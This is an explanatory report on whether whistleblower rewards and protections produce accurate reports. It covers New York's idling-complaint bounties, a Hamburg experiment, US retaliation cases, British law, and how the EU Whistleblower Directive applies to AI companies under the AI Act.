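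Away from schools and parks, the video must last at least three minutes and four seconds. It must show the date, time, licence plate and street signs, and record the engine's sound, according to the law firm Daeryun Law. The city's Department of Environmental Protection reviews the complaint and can issue a summons, which the company can contest before an administrative tribunal. The resident is paid only if the department confirms the violation and the company pays the fine, according to Streetsblog NYC's *'Pay-to'Play' Jersey Rep. Josh Gottheimer Wants to Kill Citizen Idling Enforcement* (2026).

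The City of New York (2023) expected residents to file 90,000 complaints in 2023. The Trucking Association of New York counts more than 124,000 complaints in 2024 (The Trucker, *TANY leads lawsuit against New York City's idling law*), and supporters of the program count more than 118,000 summonses that year (Streetsblog NYC, *Amazon Owes Nearly $10M Unpaid Fines for Idling in New York City*, 2026). If both figures are right, the city issued about 95 summonses for every 100 complaints. Most videos therefore probably passed the first check, although some summonses may have come from the previous year's complaints, and a summons is not a finding of guilt.

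One man has reportedly earned nearly $1 million since 2019, which would take more than 11,000 successful videos at $87.50 each. People can evidently make a good living by submitting evidence that the city has checked.

Bus and truck companies have sued to stop the program. The American Bus Association mainly objects that the city fines private fleets but not its own, which is a complaint about fairness more than accuracy. The truckers also accuse residents of "deceptive practices" and say companies have no proper forum to respond. No court has yet confirmed these allegations.

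A genuine video can also mislead, because it shows that an engine was running but may not show why. One of the companies in the truckers' suit says that its drivers idle to operate lift gates or to keep the cabin at a safe temperature in extreme weather. If an exemption applies, the person who filmed the truck has made a mistaken report.

### What the failures have in common

The schemes that went wrong paid people before anyone had independently tested their evidence. In Afghanistan, a captor could take his payment and leave before anyone checked his story. English courts held a trial before the reward was paid, but most of the witnesses stood to share it. New York pays only after the evidence has been tested, and its staff can watch the video without having to trust the person who filmed it. The city has a financial interest in the outcome because it keeps three-quarters of each fine, but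 the accused company can see the same recording.

The people accused also had little chance to answer. Guantánamo detainees waited about two years for a hearing. The historian John Langbein showed that Old Bailey judges began to accept defence lawyers partly because thief-takers were appearing as witnesses. The process in New York is only moderately better. Companies can view the videos online, but supporters of the program told Streetsblog NYC (2024) that hearings typically took place more than a year after the summons. One company in the truckers' suit reports a delay of 962 days, by which time a driver is unlikely to remember why the engine was running. Meyer (2026) reports in *Watchdog* that some companies cause part of the delay themselves by repeatedly rescheduling hearings to avoid fines.

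False accusations were also easy to make. Macdaniel's gang needed a story and a few people to swear to it, and an Afghan or Pakistani captor had only to seize a stranger and make a claim about his loyalties. In New York, someone would have to forge a video of a truck, its plate and the street, with the engine running for three minutes, to earn $87.50, and filming a real idling truck is easier. Software that could generate such videos convincingly would weaken this safeguard. Few accusations can be filmed, and video could not have shown whether a prisoner belonged to al-Qaeda.

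In terms of the earlier model, the punishment for lying could be severe, but the chance of receiving it in any one case was small. Wild was executed only after about ten years of prosecuting people for money. The bounty hunters who disappeared in Afghanistan and Pakistan probably faced even less risk.

New York's position on this is less clear. The NYC DEP's *Citizens Air Complaint Program* page cites a section of the city's air code on false and misleading documents. In 2024 the City Council considered a bill to let the city disqualify people from submitting complaints, and opponents warned that it would discourage honest complaints, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Council Bill Could Chill Citizen Reporting That Dramatically Boosted Idling Enforcement* (2024). If the city needed that power, its existing penalties may not have deterred people much.

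New York's scheme differs most from the failed ones in how it checks evidence and how hard that evidence is to fake. It is only somewhat better at letting the accused respond and at punishing lies. This suggests that checkable evidence matters more than harsh penalties. The comparison is rough, though, because a New York reporter stands to gain far less from a single lie than Macdaniel did.

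## Legal protection without payment: experiments and retaliation cases

The New Yorkers who film idling trucks don't work for the companies they report. Employees who report their employer may lose their jobs, and a law that protects those jobs is worth money to them even if it pays no reward. Some employees therefore have a reason to report whether or not anything is wrong.

Suppose a salesman earns $6,000 a month and expects his manager to dismiss him for poor work. If the law bars the company from dismissing whistleblowers and a report delays his departure by six months, the report is worth $36,000 to him. He might also drop his claim for severance pay in exchange for leaving. Perfect protection would only spare the engineer in the earlier example the $500,000 she stood to lose by reporting, but protection makes reporting better than silence for the salesman because he was going to lose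 his job anyway.

The evidence that employees file whistleblower claims to protect their own jobs is mostly anecdotal. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, quote a study of New York City's administration which claimed that some poor performers file such claims to keep their jobs or harass their supervisors. They also quote a practitioner who told USA Today in 2004 that some employees raised issues to protect themselves after "marginal performance". The practitioner found some merit in those issues, so a self-interested report can still be true.

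Protection should also bring in honest people who had been afraid to speak. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, write that employees keep quiet because they fear retaliation, don't know about regulators' whistleblower programs, or doubt that anyone will investigate. Whether protection makes the average report more or less accurate depends on how many frightened witnesses it brings in for every employee like the salesman. Researchers can count both groups in a laboratory, but rarely in real companies, because they don't know about the wrongdoing that nobody reported.

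### An experiment with employers, employees and prosecutors

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider recruited 648 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg, to play a game about misconduct at work. Each session had 30 rounds, and in each one the computer put the players into new groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who made no decisions but suffered if the employer misbehaved. A round had four steps.

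1. The employer learned whether the employee was productive or unproductive, which the computer had chosen at random, and decided whether to misbehave.
2. The employee decided whether to report.
3. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and decided whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth.
4. The employer decided whether to dismiss the employee, unless the rules of that session forbade it.

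The employer earned 50 points by misbehaving but was fined 60 if the prosecutor discovered it. The third party lost 70 points if the misbehaviour went undiscovered and 50 if the prosecutor discovered it. Employees earned a wage of 40 points, or nothing if they lost their job. A productive employee brought in 80 points for the employer, an unproductive one 30, and a computerised replacement 70. An employer therefore gained 40 points by replacing an unproductive employee and lost 10 by replacing a productive one.

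The prosecutor lost 20 points for investigating an innocent employer and none for leaving one alone. With a guilty employer, the prosecutor lost 10 points for investigating and 20 for doing nothing. Investigating a report therefore left the prosecutor 10 points better off if the report was true and 20 points worse off if it was false, so it improved the average score only if more than two-thirds of reports were true.

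The economists compared four rules for when a report protected an employee from dismissal. Under the first, reports gave no protection. Under the second, a report alone was enough. The third also required the prosecutor to investigate, and the fourth required the investigation to confirm that the employer had misbehaved. The second rule represents laws based on reasonable belief, assuming every report meets that standard, and the fourth represents laws based on fact. The table combines results from the 2020 paper with misbehaviour rates from an earlier version, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017), in *Whistle-Blower Protection*.

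| | No protection | Report alone | Report and investigation | Confirmed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unproductive employees who reported a guilty employer | 76% | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| Productive employees who reported a guilty employer | 64% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Unproductive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% | 72% | 19% |
| Productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% | 27% | 5% |
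| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 54% | 76% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |
| Employers of unproductive employees who misbehaved | 38% | 39% | 31% | 20% |
| Employers of productive employees who misbehaved | 42% | 56% | 56% | 46% |

When employees had no protection, employers dismissed 30 percent of the productive employees who reported them, even though employers lost points by doing so, and only 1 percent of those who stayed silent. When filing a report was enough to gain protection, employees reported guilty employers much more often. They also reported innocent employers more often, and the share of reports that were true fell from 71 to 58 percent.

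The unfounded reports came mainly from unproductive employees, who could keep their wage only by reporting. But productive employees, who were in almost no danger of dismissal, also reported 38 percent of innocent employers. Of the 44 people in the 2017 paper who had played a productive employee with an innocent employer, 16 never reported and 10 always did. Those 10 were more risk-averse than the 16, so they may have treated a report as free insurance against dismissal.

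These percentages are a poor guide to how many employees would lie about a real employer. Reporting was free for the players, whereas a real whistleblower may struggle to find another job, so Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer unfounded claims in real workplaces. The instructions also avoided words such as "illegal" and "whistleblowing" and described a report as a request for the prosecutor to investigate, so a player could report an innocent employer without stating anything false. The stakes were small too, since a 40-point wage was worth about €2.70 and only three of the 30 rounds counted towards a player's earnings.

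### Why more reports did not expose more misconduct

Protection did not improve detection because prosecutors became less willing to act. They investigated 93 percent of reports when employees had no protection and 65 percent when a report alone was enough to qualify for it. As a result, 38 percent of misbehaviour went undiscovered under protection, compared with 29 percent without it. Protection did not reduce misbehaviour either. Among employers of productive employees, misbehaviour rose from 42 to 56 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

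The prosecutors' caution partly reflects the points they stood to gain or lose. Without protection, 71 percent of reports were true, just above the two-thirds needed to make investigating worthwhile in points. With protection, 58 percent were true, so a prosecutor who cared only about points would have ignored them all. Many investigated anyway, perhaps out of concern for the third party. In the 2017 analysis, prosecutors who would split money equally with a stranger in a separate game were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate a report than those who would keep everything.

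Unfounded reports can't be the whole explanation. When protection required a confirmed report, 76 percent of reports were true, a higher share than with no protection, but prosecutors still investigated only 79 percent of all reports. They investigated the same share under the third rule, when barely half of reports were true. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how informative reports are once the law protects whistleblowers. If real investigators do the same, they will miss accurate tips because they suspect the whistleblowers' motives.

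Protection worked better in another version of the game, in which the replacement worker was no more productive than an unproductive employee. Employers then had little reason to dismiss unproductive employees who kept quiet. They dismissed only 18 percent of them, compared with 77 percent of those who reported, so fear of dismissal had a greater effect. Protection raised the reporting of guilty employers from about half to more than 90 percent, and misbehaviour by employers of unproductive employees fell from 50 to 32 percent. Prosecutors again became more sceptical, and unfounded reports rose from about 5 percent to between 48 and 61 percent, depending on the employee's productivity.

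### Should protection depend on belief or on fact?

In the experiment, requiring confirmation removed most unfounded reports and hardly reduced true ones. It also lowered the rate at which prosecutors investigated an innocent employer or missed a guilty one, from 41 percent when a report alone was enough to 23 percent. The 2017 paper concluded that stricter requirements worked better and that the G20's recommendation of easy access to protection might have unintended effects.

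The economists tested this conclusion by letting investigations miss 30 percent of misbehaviour. Employees still reported most guilty employers, though productive employees reported innocent ones somewhat more often than before. In another test, every investigation took 10 points from the employer, even if the employer was innocent, but this did not discourage unfounded reports.

By 2020 Mechtenberg and colleagues had dropped the stronger conclusion and wrote that they did not mean the confirmed-report rule as a policy recommendation. In the game, an investigation settled the matter at once, but real whistleblowers may wait years. The German nurse Brigitte Heinisch was dismissed by her employer in 2005. Several German courts refused to overturn the dismissal, although she had reported real problems, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour only in 2011.

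A more serious limitation is that employees in the game knew for certain whether their employer was guilty. Suppose an accountant is 70 percent sure that her firm is hiding losses, and dismissal would cost her $500,000. Even under a fact-based law that always protected her if she was right, the 30 percent chance that she was wrong would leave her with an expected loss of $150,000. If she gained nothing from reporting, she would probably stay silent, even though a regulator would want to hear from someone with her evidence. The experiment can't show how many such reports a fact-based law would suppress.

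The main argument for a reasonable-belief standard is that an employee rarely has the documents or the power to prove a fraud, while the authorities have both. The EU directive ("reasonable grounds to believe") and California's SB 53 ("reasonable cause to believe") both allow for the possibility that a whistleblower is wrong.

The argument against legal protection is that courts may struggle to recognise a weak claim. Inside information is often complicated, so a baseless allegation can sound reasonable to a judge. A comparison of 23 countries by Thüsing and Forst, which Mechtenberg and colleagues cite, found that employees often keep their protection even if there was no wrongdoing. Penalties for unsubstantiated claims are generally mild or nonexistent.

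In principle, the standard already excludes liars, since someone who knows that an accusation is false can't reasonably believe it. In the experiment, no court ever catches such a person. A tribunal that asks what the employee saw, and whether an ordinary colleague would have drawn the same conclusion, should catch some liars without requiring proof of fraud. This will be harder when the employee was the only witness.

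### Unemployment benefits and workplace-safety complaints

Employees' fear of losing their jobs also depends on how they would fare afterwards, and more generous unemployment benefits make dismissal less costly. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020), who also worked on the study of False Claims Act suits, used large increases in American unemployment benefits to measure this effect. If fear keeps employees quiet, they should complain more when benefits rise.

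The researchers counted employees' safety complaints at individual workplaces. After benefits rose, employees filed more complaints, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in firms with poor employee relations, weak internal controls or little outside monitoring, where retaliation seemed more likely. An earlier version, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9 percent. That figure is extrapolated from changes in benefits, since no existing law prevents every dismissal.

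The researchers treat the extra violations and penalties as evidence that the added complaints had merit, and they rule out higher benefits as a cause of more misconduct. At least some of the added complaints were probably right, but as a group they could still have been right less often than the old ones, like the extra tips in the earlier example of an agency that introduced a reward. Inspectors may also find hazards that the complaint didn't mention, so a violation doesn't always confirm the complaint.

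A poor performer who loses his job can receive unemployment benefits without reporting anything, whereas whistleblower protection covers only those who report. Higher benefits therefore reduce the fear of reporting but give the salesman no new reason to invent a complaint. The study is good evidence that fear suppresses accurate reports, but it can't show how many weak reports a whistleblower protection law would attract.

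*When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* finds that in counties that joined a federal immigration enforcement program, complaints to the safety regulator fell at workplaces with many Hispanic workers, while injuries rose. The rise in injuries suggests that fear silenced workers with valid complaints, not only those with baseless ones.

### What happens to retaliation complaints

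Americans who suffer retaliation for reporting fraud at a public company can complain under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. They must first go to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace-safety regulator, which also investigates retaliation under many other laws. OSHA can order the employer to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages. Either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and the employee can go to federal court if the process takes too long.

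The legal scholar Richard Moberly found in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) that only 3.6 percent of Sarbanes-Oxley complainants obtained relief at the first stage during the Act's first three years, and only 6.5 percent won on appeal. Figures for all the whistleblower laws that OSHA handles are better for employees because they include settlements. According to Mechtenberg and colleagues, requests for protection rose from 1,842 in 2006 to 3,335 in 2016. Of the cases OSHA completed in 2016, it dismissed 50 percent and employees withdrew 21 percent, so at most 29 percent ended in a settlement or a decision in the employee's favour. From 2006 to 2016, OSHA dismissed 56 percent of 27,921 cases.

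The 2020 paper cites the high dismissal rate in a discussion of claims without merit, but a dismissed complaint doesn't mean that the original report was false. OSHA decides whether the employer punished someone for a report that the law protects. Suppose an analyst correctly reports that her firm has inflated its profits, and the firm later closes her entire department for unrelated reasons. Her retaliation complaint should fail even though her report was true. If a colleague misreads a contract and is fired for reporting a fraud that never happened, his complaint can succeed. Complaints also fail because employees miss the deadline or work for companies that the law doesn't cover.

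A shortage of staff or interest can lead to dismissals too. Law360's *OSHA Falling Short On COVID-19 Whistleblower Cases* describes how OSHA handled more than 1,700 complaints related to Covid-19 between April and early August 2020. According to the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights, OSHA dismissed 54 percent without investigating and resolved only 2 percent in that period. In Fortune's *Workers are getting fired and penalized for reporting COVID safety violations* (2020), a KHN article, the Labor Department said that OSHA had received five new whistleblower staff that year and had asked for ten more. These were mostly not fraud cases, but they show that a dismissal rate can't measure honesty, because OSHA hadn't investigated most of the complaints it dismissed.

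A successful retaliation complaint is slightly better evidence about the original report, because the employee must show a reasonable basis for it. In 2017 OSHA ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate a branch manager and pay her $577,500. As Temple Law recounts, she had reported that bankers under her were opening accounts without customers' consent. OSHA accepted that she reasonably believed this was fraud, but did not have to decide whether each banker had committed a crime.

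The case of Trevor Murray, a former strategist at the bank UBS, shows that a verdict may reveal little about the alleged fraud. Murray said that colleagues had pressed him to slant his research, and UBS argued that he couldn't reasonably have believed they were breaking the law. SHRM's *Supreme Court to Hear Whistleblower Retaliation Case* reports that a jury awarded him $653,300 in lost pay and $250,000 in other damages. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the jury had not had to find that UBS meant to retaliate. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that no such finding was needed. Hunton's *SCOTUS Holding Reinforces Employee Friendly SOX Whistleblower Burden* explains that an employee has to show only that the report was a "contributing factor" in the employer's decision. In 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict again, this time because of how the judge had explained "contributing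 factor" to the jury. None of these rulings depended on whether Murray's colleagues had broken the law.

### Britain drops good faith and adds the public interest

British law used to consider a whistleblower's motive as well as the basis for the report. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 generally protected workers only if they made disclosures in good faith. In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), an administrator accused her manager of fraud and other misconduct. The tribunal accepted that she reasonably believed the allegations but found that personal antagonism had motivated her, so she lost her claim. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision.

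A motive test can exclude accurate reports, because a person with a grudge may still have good evidence. Engstrom found that business rivals often succeed in False Claims Act suits, which suggests the same. The test also encouraged employers to attack the whistleblower's character. Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the inquiry into the doctor Harold Shipman's murders, recommended in 2004 that Parliament remove the words "in good faith".

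Parliament had a separate reason to narrow the law. In *Parkins v Sodexho* (2002), the Employment Appeal Tribunal had ruled that a breach of a worker's own contract could count as wrongdoing under the Act. A worker in a private dispute could therefore claim to be a whistleblower. This was attractive because whistleblowers can claim unfair dismissal without the usual minimum length of service, and the law does not cap their compensation.

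The Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 dealt with both problems. Workers now have to reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest. Bad faith no longer defeats a claim, but a tribunal can reduce compensation by up to 25 percent. A worker who reports a real fraud out of spite and has a claim worth £40,000 would still receive at least £30,000.

The public-interest test has proved fairly easy to pass. In *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), a director at an estate agency alleged that the firm had misstated its accounts to reduce commission payments. He was mainly concerned for his own income, but about 100 senior managers stood to lose money. The Court of Appeal upheld his protection because he also had the other managers in mind. It told tribunals to consider how many people the wrongdoing affects, how serious and deliberate it is, and who is responsible.

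The test therefore excludes some purely private disputes but still protects people who report partly for their own benefit. It does little to identify false reports, because an invented fraud can seem as important to the public as a real one. Tribunals still have to rely on the reasonable-belief requirement to identify them.

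## The EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects whistleblowers regardless of motive, so an employee who reports a manager out of spite has the same protection as one who reports out of conscience. In Britain, by contrast, a whistleblower who acts in bad faith can lose up to a quarter of their compensation. The EU doesn't require its member states to pay whistleblowers, which makes Europe a natural comparison with the American reward programs.

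The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets standards that each member state has to meet through its own laws. States had until December 2021 to pass these laws, and companies with 50 to 249 workers had two more years to set up reporting channels. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) reports that all 27 states had passed laws by April 2026, but that none fully complied. Because whistleblowers depend on these national laws, some have less protection in practice than the Directive requires.

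### Who can report, and about what

The Directive protects people who learn of wrongdoing through their work. They include employees, civil servants, freelancers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers, as well as former employees and job applicants. The Directive also covers people who help with a report, and the whistleblower's colleagues or relatives whom the employer might punish.

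The Directive does not protect bystanders, such as someone who films a stranger's truck. In the preamble, the European Union explains that bystanders don't depend on the company for their living and so don't need protection from retaliation. This rule also excludes many of the outsiders who can claim awards from the SEC, such as competitors and independent analysts.

The report has to concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the Directive lists, which include public procurement, financial services, product safety, the environment, public health and data protection. Member states may add other areas. A breach can be an act that appears lawful but defeats the purpose of a rule, or one that hasn't happened yet but is very likely to. The Directive doesn't override national rules on classified information, and member states may send purely personal disputes between colleagues to a different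 procedure.

### Where to take a report

A company with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel for reports. It must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within another three months, tell the whistleblower how it is responding. Each member state must also name outside authorities that accept reports. They have the same deadlines, but can take six months instead of three in a difficult case.

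Employees can report internally or go straight to an authority without losing their protection. States have to encourage internal reporting when the company can fix the problem and the employee doesn't fear retaliation. Spagnolo and colleagues recommended giving employees the same choice in reward programs.

States may let their authorities close reports that are clearly minor or that repeat an earlier report without adding anything important. When many reports arrive at once, the authorities can deal with the serious ones first. These powers would only partly solve a problem like that of the SEC's two prolific senders, because the authority would have to give reasons each time it closed a repetitive report, and the sender could ask a court to review the decision.

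A whistleblower can go public and keep their protection in any of these situations:

- They reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- They reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
- They reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or achieve little, perhaps because the authority is itself involved.

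Nobody has to confirm the accusation first. A newspaper reader therefore can't infer from a whistleblower's legal protection that the story is true.

### Honest mistakes, exaggerations and lies

To be protected, whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it. A reasonable suspicion is enough, even without proof. The preamble excludes "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay" and information that is already fully public.

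The hospital clerk from the first section would keep her protection if she had misread two charges for the same patient and the mistake was reasonable, but she would have none if she had forged the invoices. Her protection is less clear if she found ten false invoices but reported thousands. The preamble denies protection to people who knowingly report misleading information, but she had good grounds for part of what she said. The Directive has no separate rule for exaggeration, so a national court would have to decide whether her employer could punish her.

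States must also penalise people who knowingly report false information and provide for compensation to those they harm. A state may treat whistleblowers more generously than the Directive requires, but it can't drop this penalty. Under the preamble, penalties should not be so heavy that they deter honest people from reporting.

The Directive lets each member state set the size of the penalty for knowingly false reports, so the deterrent may vary widely across the EU. The deterrent also depends on how often authorities prove that someone lied.

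The accused are entitled to the presumption of innocence, a hearing and access to their file, and the authorities must keep their identity confidential during an investigation.

### Who has to prove retaliation

Under the directive, a whistleblower has to show only that they made a report and then suffered some harm, such as a dismissal. The court then presumes that the employer was retaliating, and the employer must prove that it had good reasons for its action. The directive's preamble justifies this on the grounds that employers usually give another reason for retaliating and have more power and resources to document their version of events. An American who complains under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by contrast, has to show that the report contributed to the employer's decision.

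This helps honest employees, but it also helps the salesman in the previous section, who reports to keep his job. Suppose he reports his company on Monday and it dismisses him on Friday. A company with a year of his poor sales figures and written warnings can probably justify the dismissal, but one whose managers never wrote anything down may prefer to pay him to leave. The Directive also requires states to offer temporary remedies while a case continues, so a court could keep him in his job for six months even if he eventually loses.

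Under the directive, a whistleblower still needs reasonable grounds for an accusation. The Hamburg experiment had no such requirement, so its unfounded reports suggest a risk for Europe but don't show how large that risk is.

The Directive's rules on documents may do more than its penalties to make reports accurate, because an authority can check documents more easily than one person's recollection. Employees who lawfully have access to a document can copy it and hand it over even if their contract forbids this. They also aren't civilly liable for looking at files they don't normally use or at a co-worker's emails, though they can still be criminally liable for hacking or trespass. An employer can't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent a report, and employees can't sign away their rights. The protection covers only what the whistleblower reasonably thinks is necessary to reveal the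 breach, so an engineer who hands over a test report isn't protected for adding the company's unrelated trade secrets.

### How the Directive reaches AI companies

The Directive applies to reports of infringements of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, under Article 87 of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). The Act doesn't have its own system of whistleblower protection.

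That protection began on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's statement in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). People who reported a breach of the AI Act before then had no automatic protection. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, notes that they might still have qualified if the same conduct broke another EU law that the Directive covers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, warns that some member states may apply the new protection late.

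Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act covers companies outside the EU if they offer their models there. A researcher in San Francisco could therefore report a breach of European law by an American company. But if the company then fired her in California, she might not be able to use a European country's employment law against it. AIWI advises American insiders to ask a lawyer whether they qualify for protection under the SEC's rules.

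The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act six days before the protection began. It postponed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants, and simplified paperwork for smaller companies. It also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. These changes affect what counts as a breach, though none of them took protection away from whistleblowers. For example, the duties for recruitment systems now start in December 2027, so an engineer who reports in October 2026 that such a system lacks the required controls is describing a breach that can't yet occur. She could argue that one is very likely, but the company would still have more than a year to fix the system.

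The postponement doesn't affect the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, examine a model and order a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

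### The AI Office's reporting channel

The AI Office opened a channel for whistleblowers in late November 2025, eight months before they had automatic protection. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. They need a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models or certain other AI systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says reports can cover subjects including banned practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

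A whistleblower can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page explains that the AI Office can ask questions through a secure inbox, and the whistleblower can answer there without giving a name. People outside the companies can use separate complaint channels, but they have to identify themselves.

The inbox makes anonymous reports easier to check. An investigator who receives a vague accusation can use it to ask for the date of a test, the name of a file or the wording of an email. Someone who is lying has to keep inventing details, which the AI Office can compare with documents it demands from the company. The IRS closes many claims because they are too vague, and follow-up questions might have made some of them specific enough to pursue.

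Anonymity also weakens the penalty for lying, since a state can't punish someone it can't identify. But an anonymous report does little for an employee who wants to save their job, because they have to give up their anonymity and prove they made the report before a court will presume retaliation. So the people most likely to lie safely in anonymous reports are those who want to hurt a company and expect nothing for themselves.

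A report to the AI Office counts as a report to an outside authority under the Directive, so the whistleblower needs the same reasonable grounds as someone who reports to a national regulator.

### One covered report and one that isn't

Suppose a safety researcher works in Paris for a company that provides one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The AI Act requires such companies to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In September 2026 she learns that hospital software running on the model has recommended wrong doses, seriously injuring two patients. Her manager writes in an email that the company won't tell the AI Office because it is about to launch a new version. She sends the email and the incident log to the AI Office through the office's reporting channel.

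The Directive covers her report. She learned of the matter at work, the conduct she describes would break the AI Act, and the email gives her reasonable grounds to believe her report is true. If the company dismisses her a month later, it has to prove it had another good reason. She stays protected even if investigators find that a nurse's typing error caused the injuries.

Now suppose there was no such incident. The company has tested its next model, written down the risks and taken the measures the Act requires. The researcher accepts all this but thinks the model will be too dangerous to release, because the tests can't show how it will behave when it is more capable. She asks her managers to delay it, they refuse, and she tells the AI Office. She is reporting a disagreement about risk and knows of no rule the company has broken, so the Directive doesn't protect her, even if her fear is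 well founded and many of her colleagues share it. She would have to rely on her contract, ordinary French employment law or any wider protection France offers.

The line between the two cases isn't always clear. She would qualify if she had reasonable grounds to think the company's conduct was a breach, even if a lawyer later told her it wasn't. She might also qualify if the company followed the wording of a rule but defeated its purpose, for instance by choosing tests it knew the model would pass.

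This gives researchers in her position a reason to exaggerate. She risks her job if she writes honestly that the company has followed the rules but she is still afraid, and she has a better chance of protection, at least until somebody checks, if she claims that it concealed a risk from the AI Office. When an AI insider alleges a legal violation, readers should therefore ask whether the evidence shows a violation or only a worrying decision. The same rule can also suppress accurate warnings, because some researchers will say nothing when they can't name a breach.

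### Why Europe has no accuracy rate

The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly figures on the reports their authorities receive, the resulting investigations and their outcomes, but only if the figures are available centrally. A country that never collects them therefore doesn't have to send any. The figures also exclude reports that employees make inside their companies.

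Even complete figures would be a poor measure of accuracy because, as with the SEC's figures, nobody would know how many of the uninvestigated reports were true. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* calls for authorities to systematically collect and publish data on procedures, outcomes and follow-up, so that people can judge whether the national systems work. The Committee advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society.

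The Commission's evaluation was due on 17 December 2025. In *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, Nowers and Terracol (2026) report that its questionnaire stayed open until 22 April 2026, four months after the deadline. The Commission had already published a report in July 2024 on whether national laws matched the Directive. According to Whistleblowing Monitor, that report found widespread problems, but it reviewed legal texts and so couldn't show whether whistleblowers were right.

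Britain left the EU before the Directive's deadline. Its financial regulator, the FCA, which did not pay rewards, received 1,340 disclosures from whistleblowers in 2014/15. According to Allen & Overy's *Under fire?*, 24 percent of them, or about 320, contributed to enforcement or consumer protection or were otherwise of "significant value" to the regulator.

The FCA's 24 percent and the SEC's much lower award rate, about 0.2 percent of tips, don't show that unpaid whistleblowers are more reliable. The FCA figure measures how useful the reports were to the regulator, not how accurate they were, while an SEC award requires even more than a fine. Fewer than 1 percent of the British regulators' whistleblowing cases led to a fine, as the first section noted, so the FCA's rate for the same reports would also be under 1 percent if it were measured by fines.

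The two agencies also hear from different people. Anyone can send the SEC a tip, and one person can send thousands. European countries that follow the Directive closely would count reports from people connected through work to the organisation they report, many of whom could have told their employer first. If companies fix the simpler problems internally, the authorities receive the harder cases and could confirm a smaller share of reports even though employees are just as accurate.

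A fairer comparison would need the random checks suggested earlier for the SEC and IRS, applied to the same kind of accusation and with the same definition of "true" in Europe and the United States. Without those checks, the European evidence can't show that protection alone produces better reports than protection with payment.

### Europe's case against rewards

The best-known European argument against rewards is still the 2014 note by the FCA and PRA. Besides warning about rumours and entrapment, the regulators objected that rewards help only the few people whose information leads to a fine. They wrote that whistleblowers wanted better protection for everyone more than large payments for a few. The British Bankers' Association and the whistleblowers' organisations they consulted also opposed rewards.

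This is a reasonable argument about fairness, but a weaker one about how many people come forward, because the prospect of a reward can persuade employees to report even if they end up with nothing. A country can also offer both payment and protection, as the United States does through the False Claims Act.

The regulators also thought that rewards would require a complex and expensive system, generate large legal fees and tempt employees to bypass their companies' internal channels. Heese and colleagues later found no detectable fall in internal reporting when rewards under the False Claims Act rose. But their result comes from people who eventually sued, so it may not hold for bank employees in London.

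Some objections concern values. The regulators already expected people in finance to report wrongdoing as part of their duties and disliked the idea of paying them for it. They also feared that the public would resent payments of perhaps millions of pounds to people who were already rich. Better data on false reports wouldn't answer either objection. In *Theo Nyreröd* (Whistleblower Network News, 2022), Nyreröd traces some of Europe's distrust to memories of informers under dictatorships, which is also more a moral objection than a prediction about accuracy.

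The note reports that whistleblowing cases at the FCA rose by 55 percent in 2012 and 42 percent in 2013. The regulator expected another 30 percent rise in 2014, to about 1,200 cases, which would almost triple the number in three years without a reward. A similar increase after a reward program began wouldn't prove that the money caused it.

### The reply from supporters of rewards

The regulators also wrote that there was no empirical evidence that American incentives raised the number or quality of disclosures. Nyreröd and Spagnolo replied that much of what official bodies had written about rewards either lacked evidence or contradicted independent research. Whistleblower Network News quotes them as calling statements like the regulators' "at best problematic and at worst incorrect".

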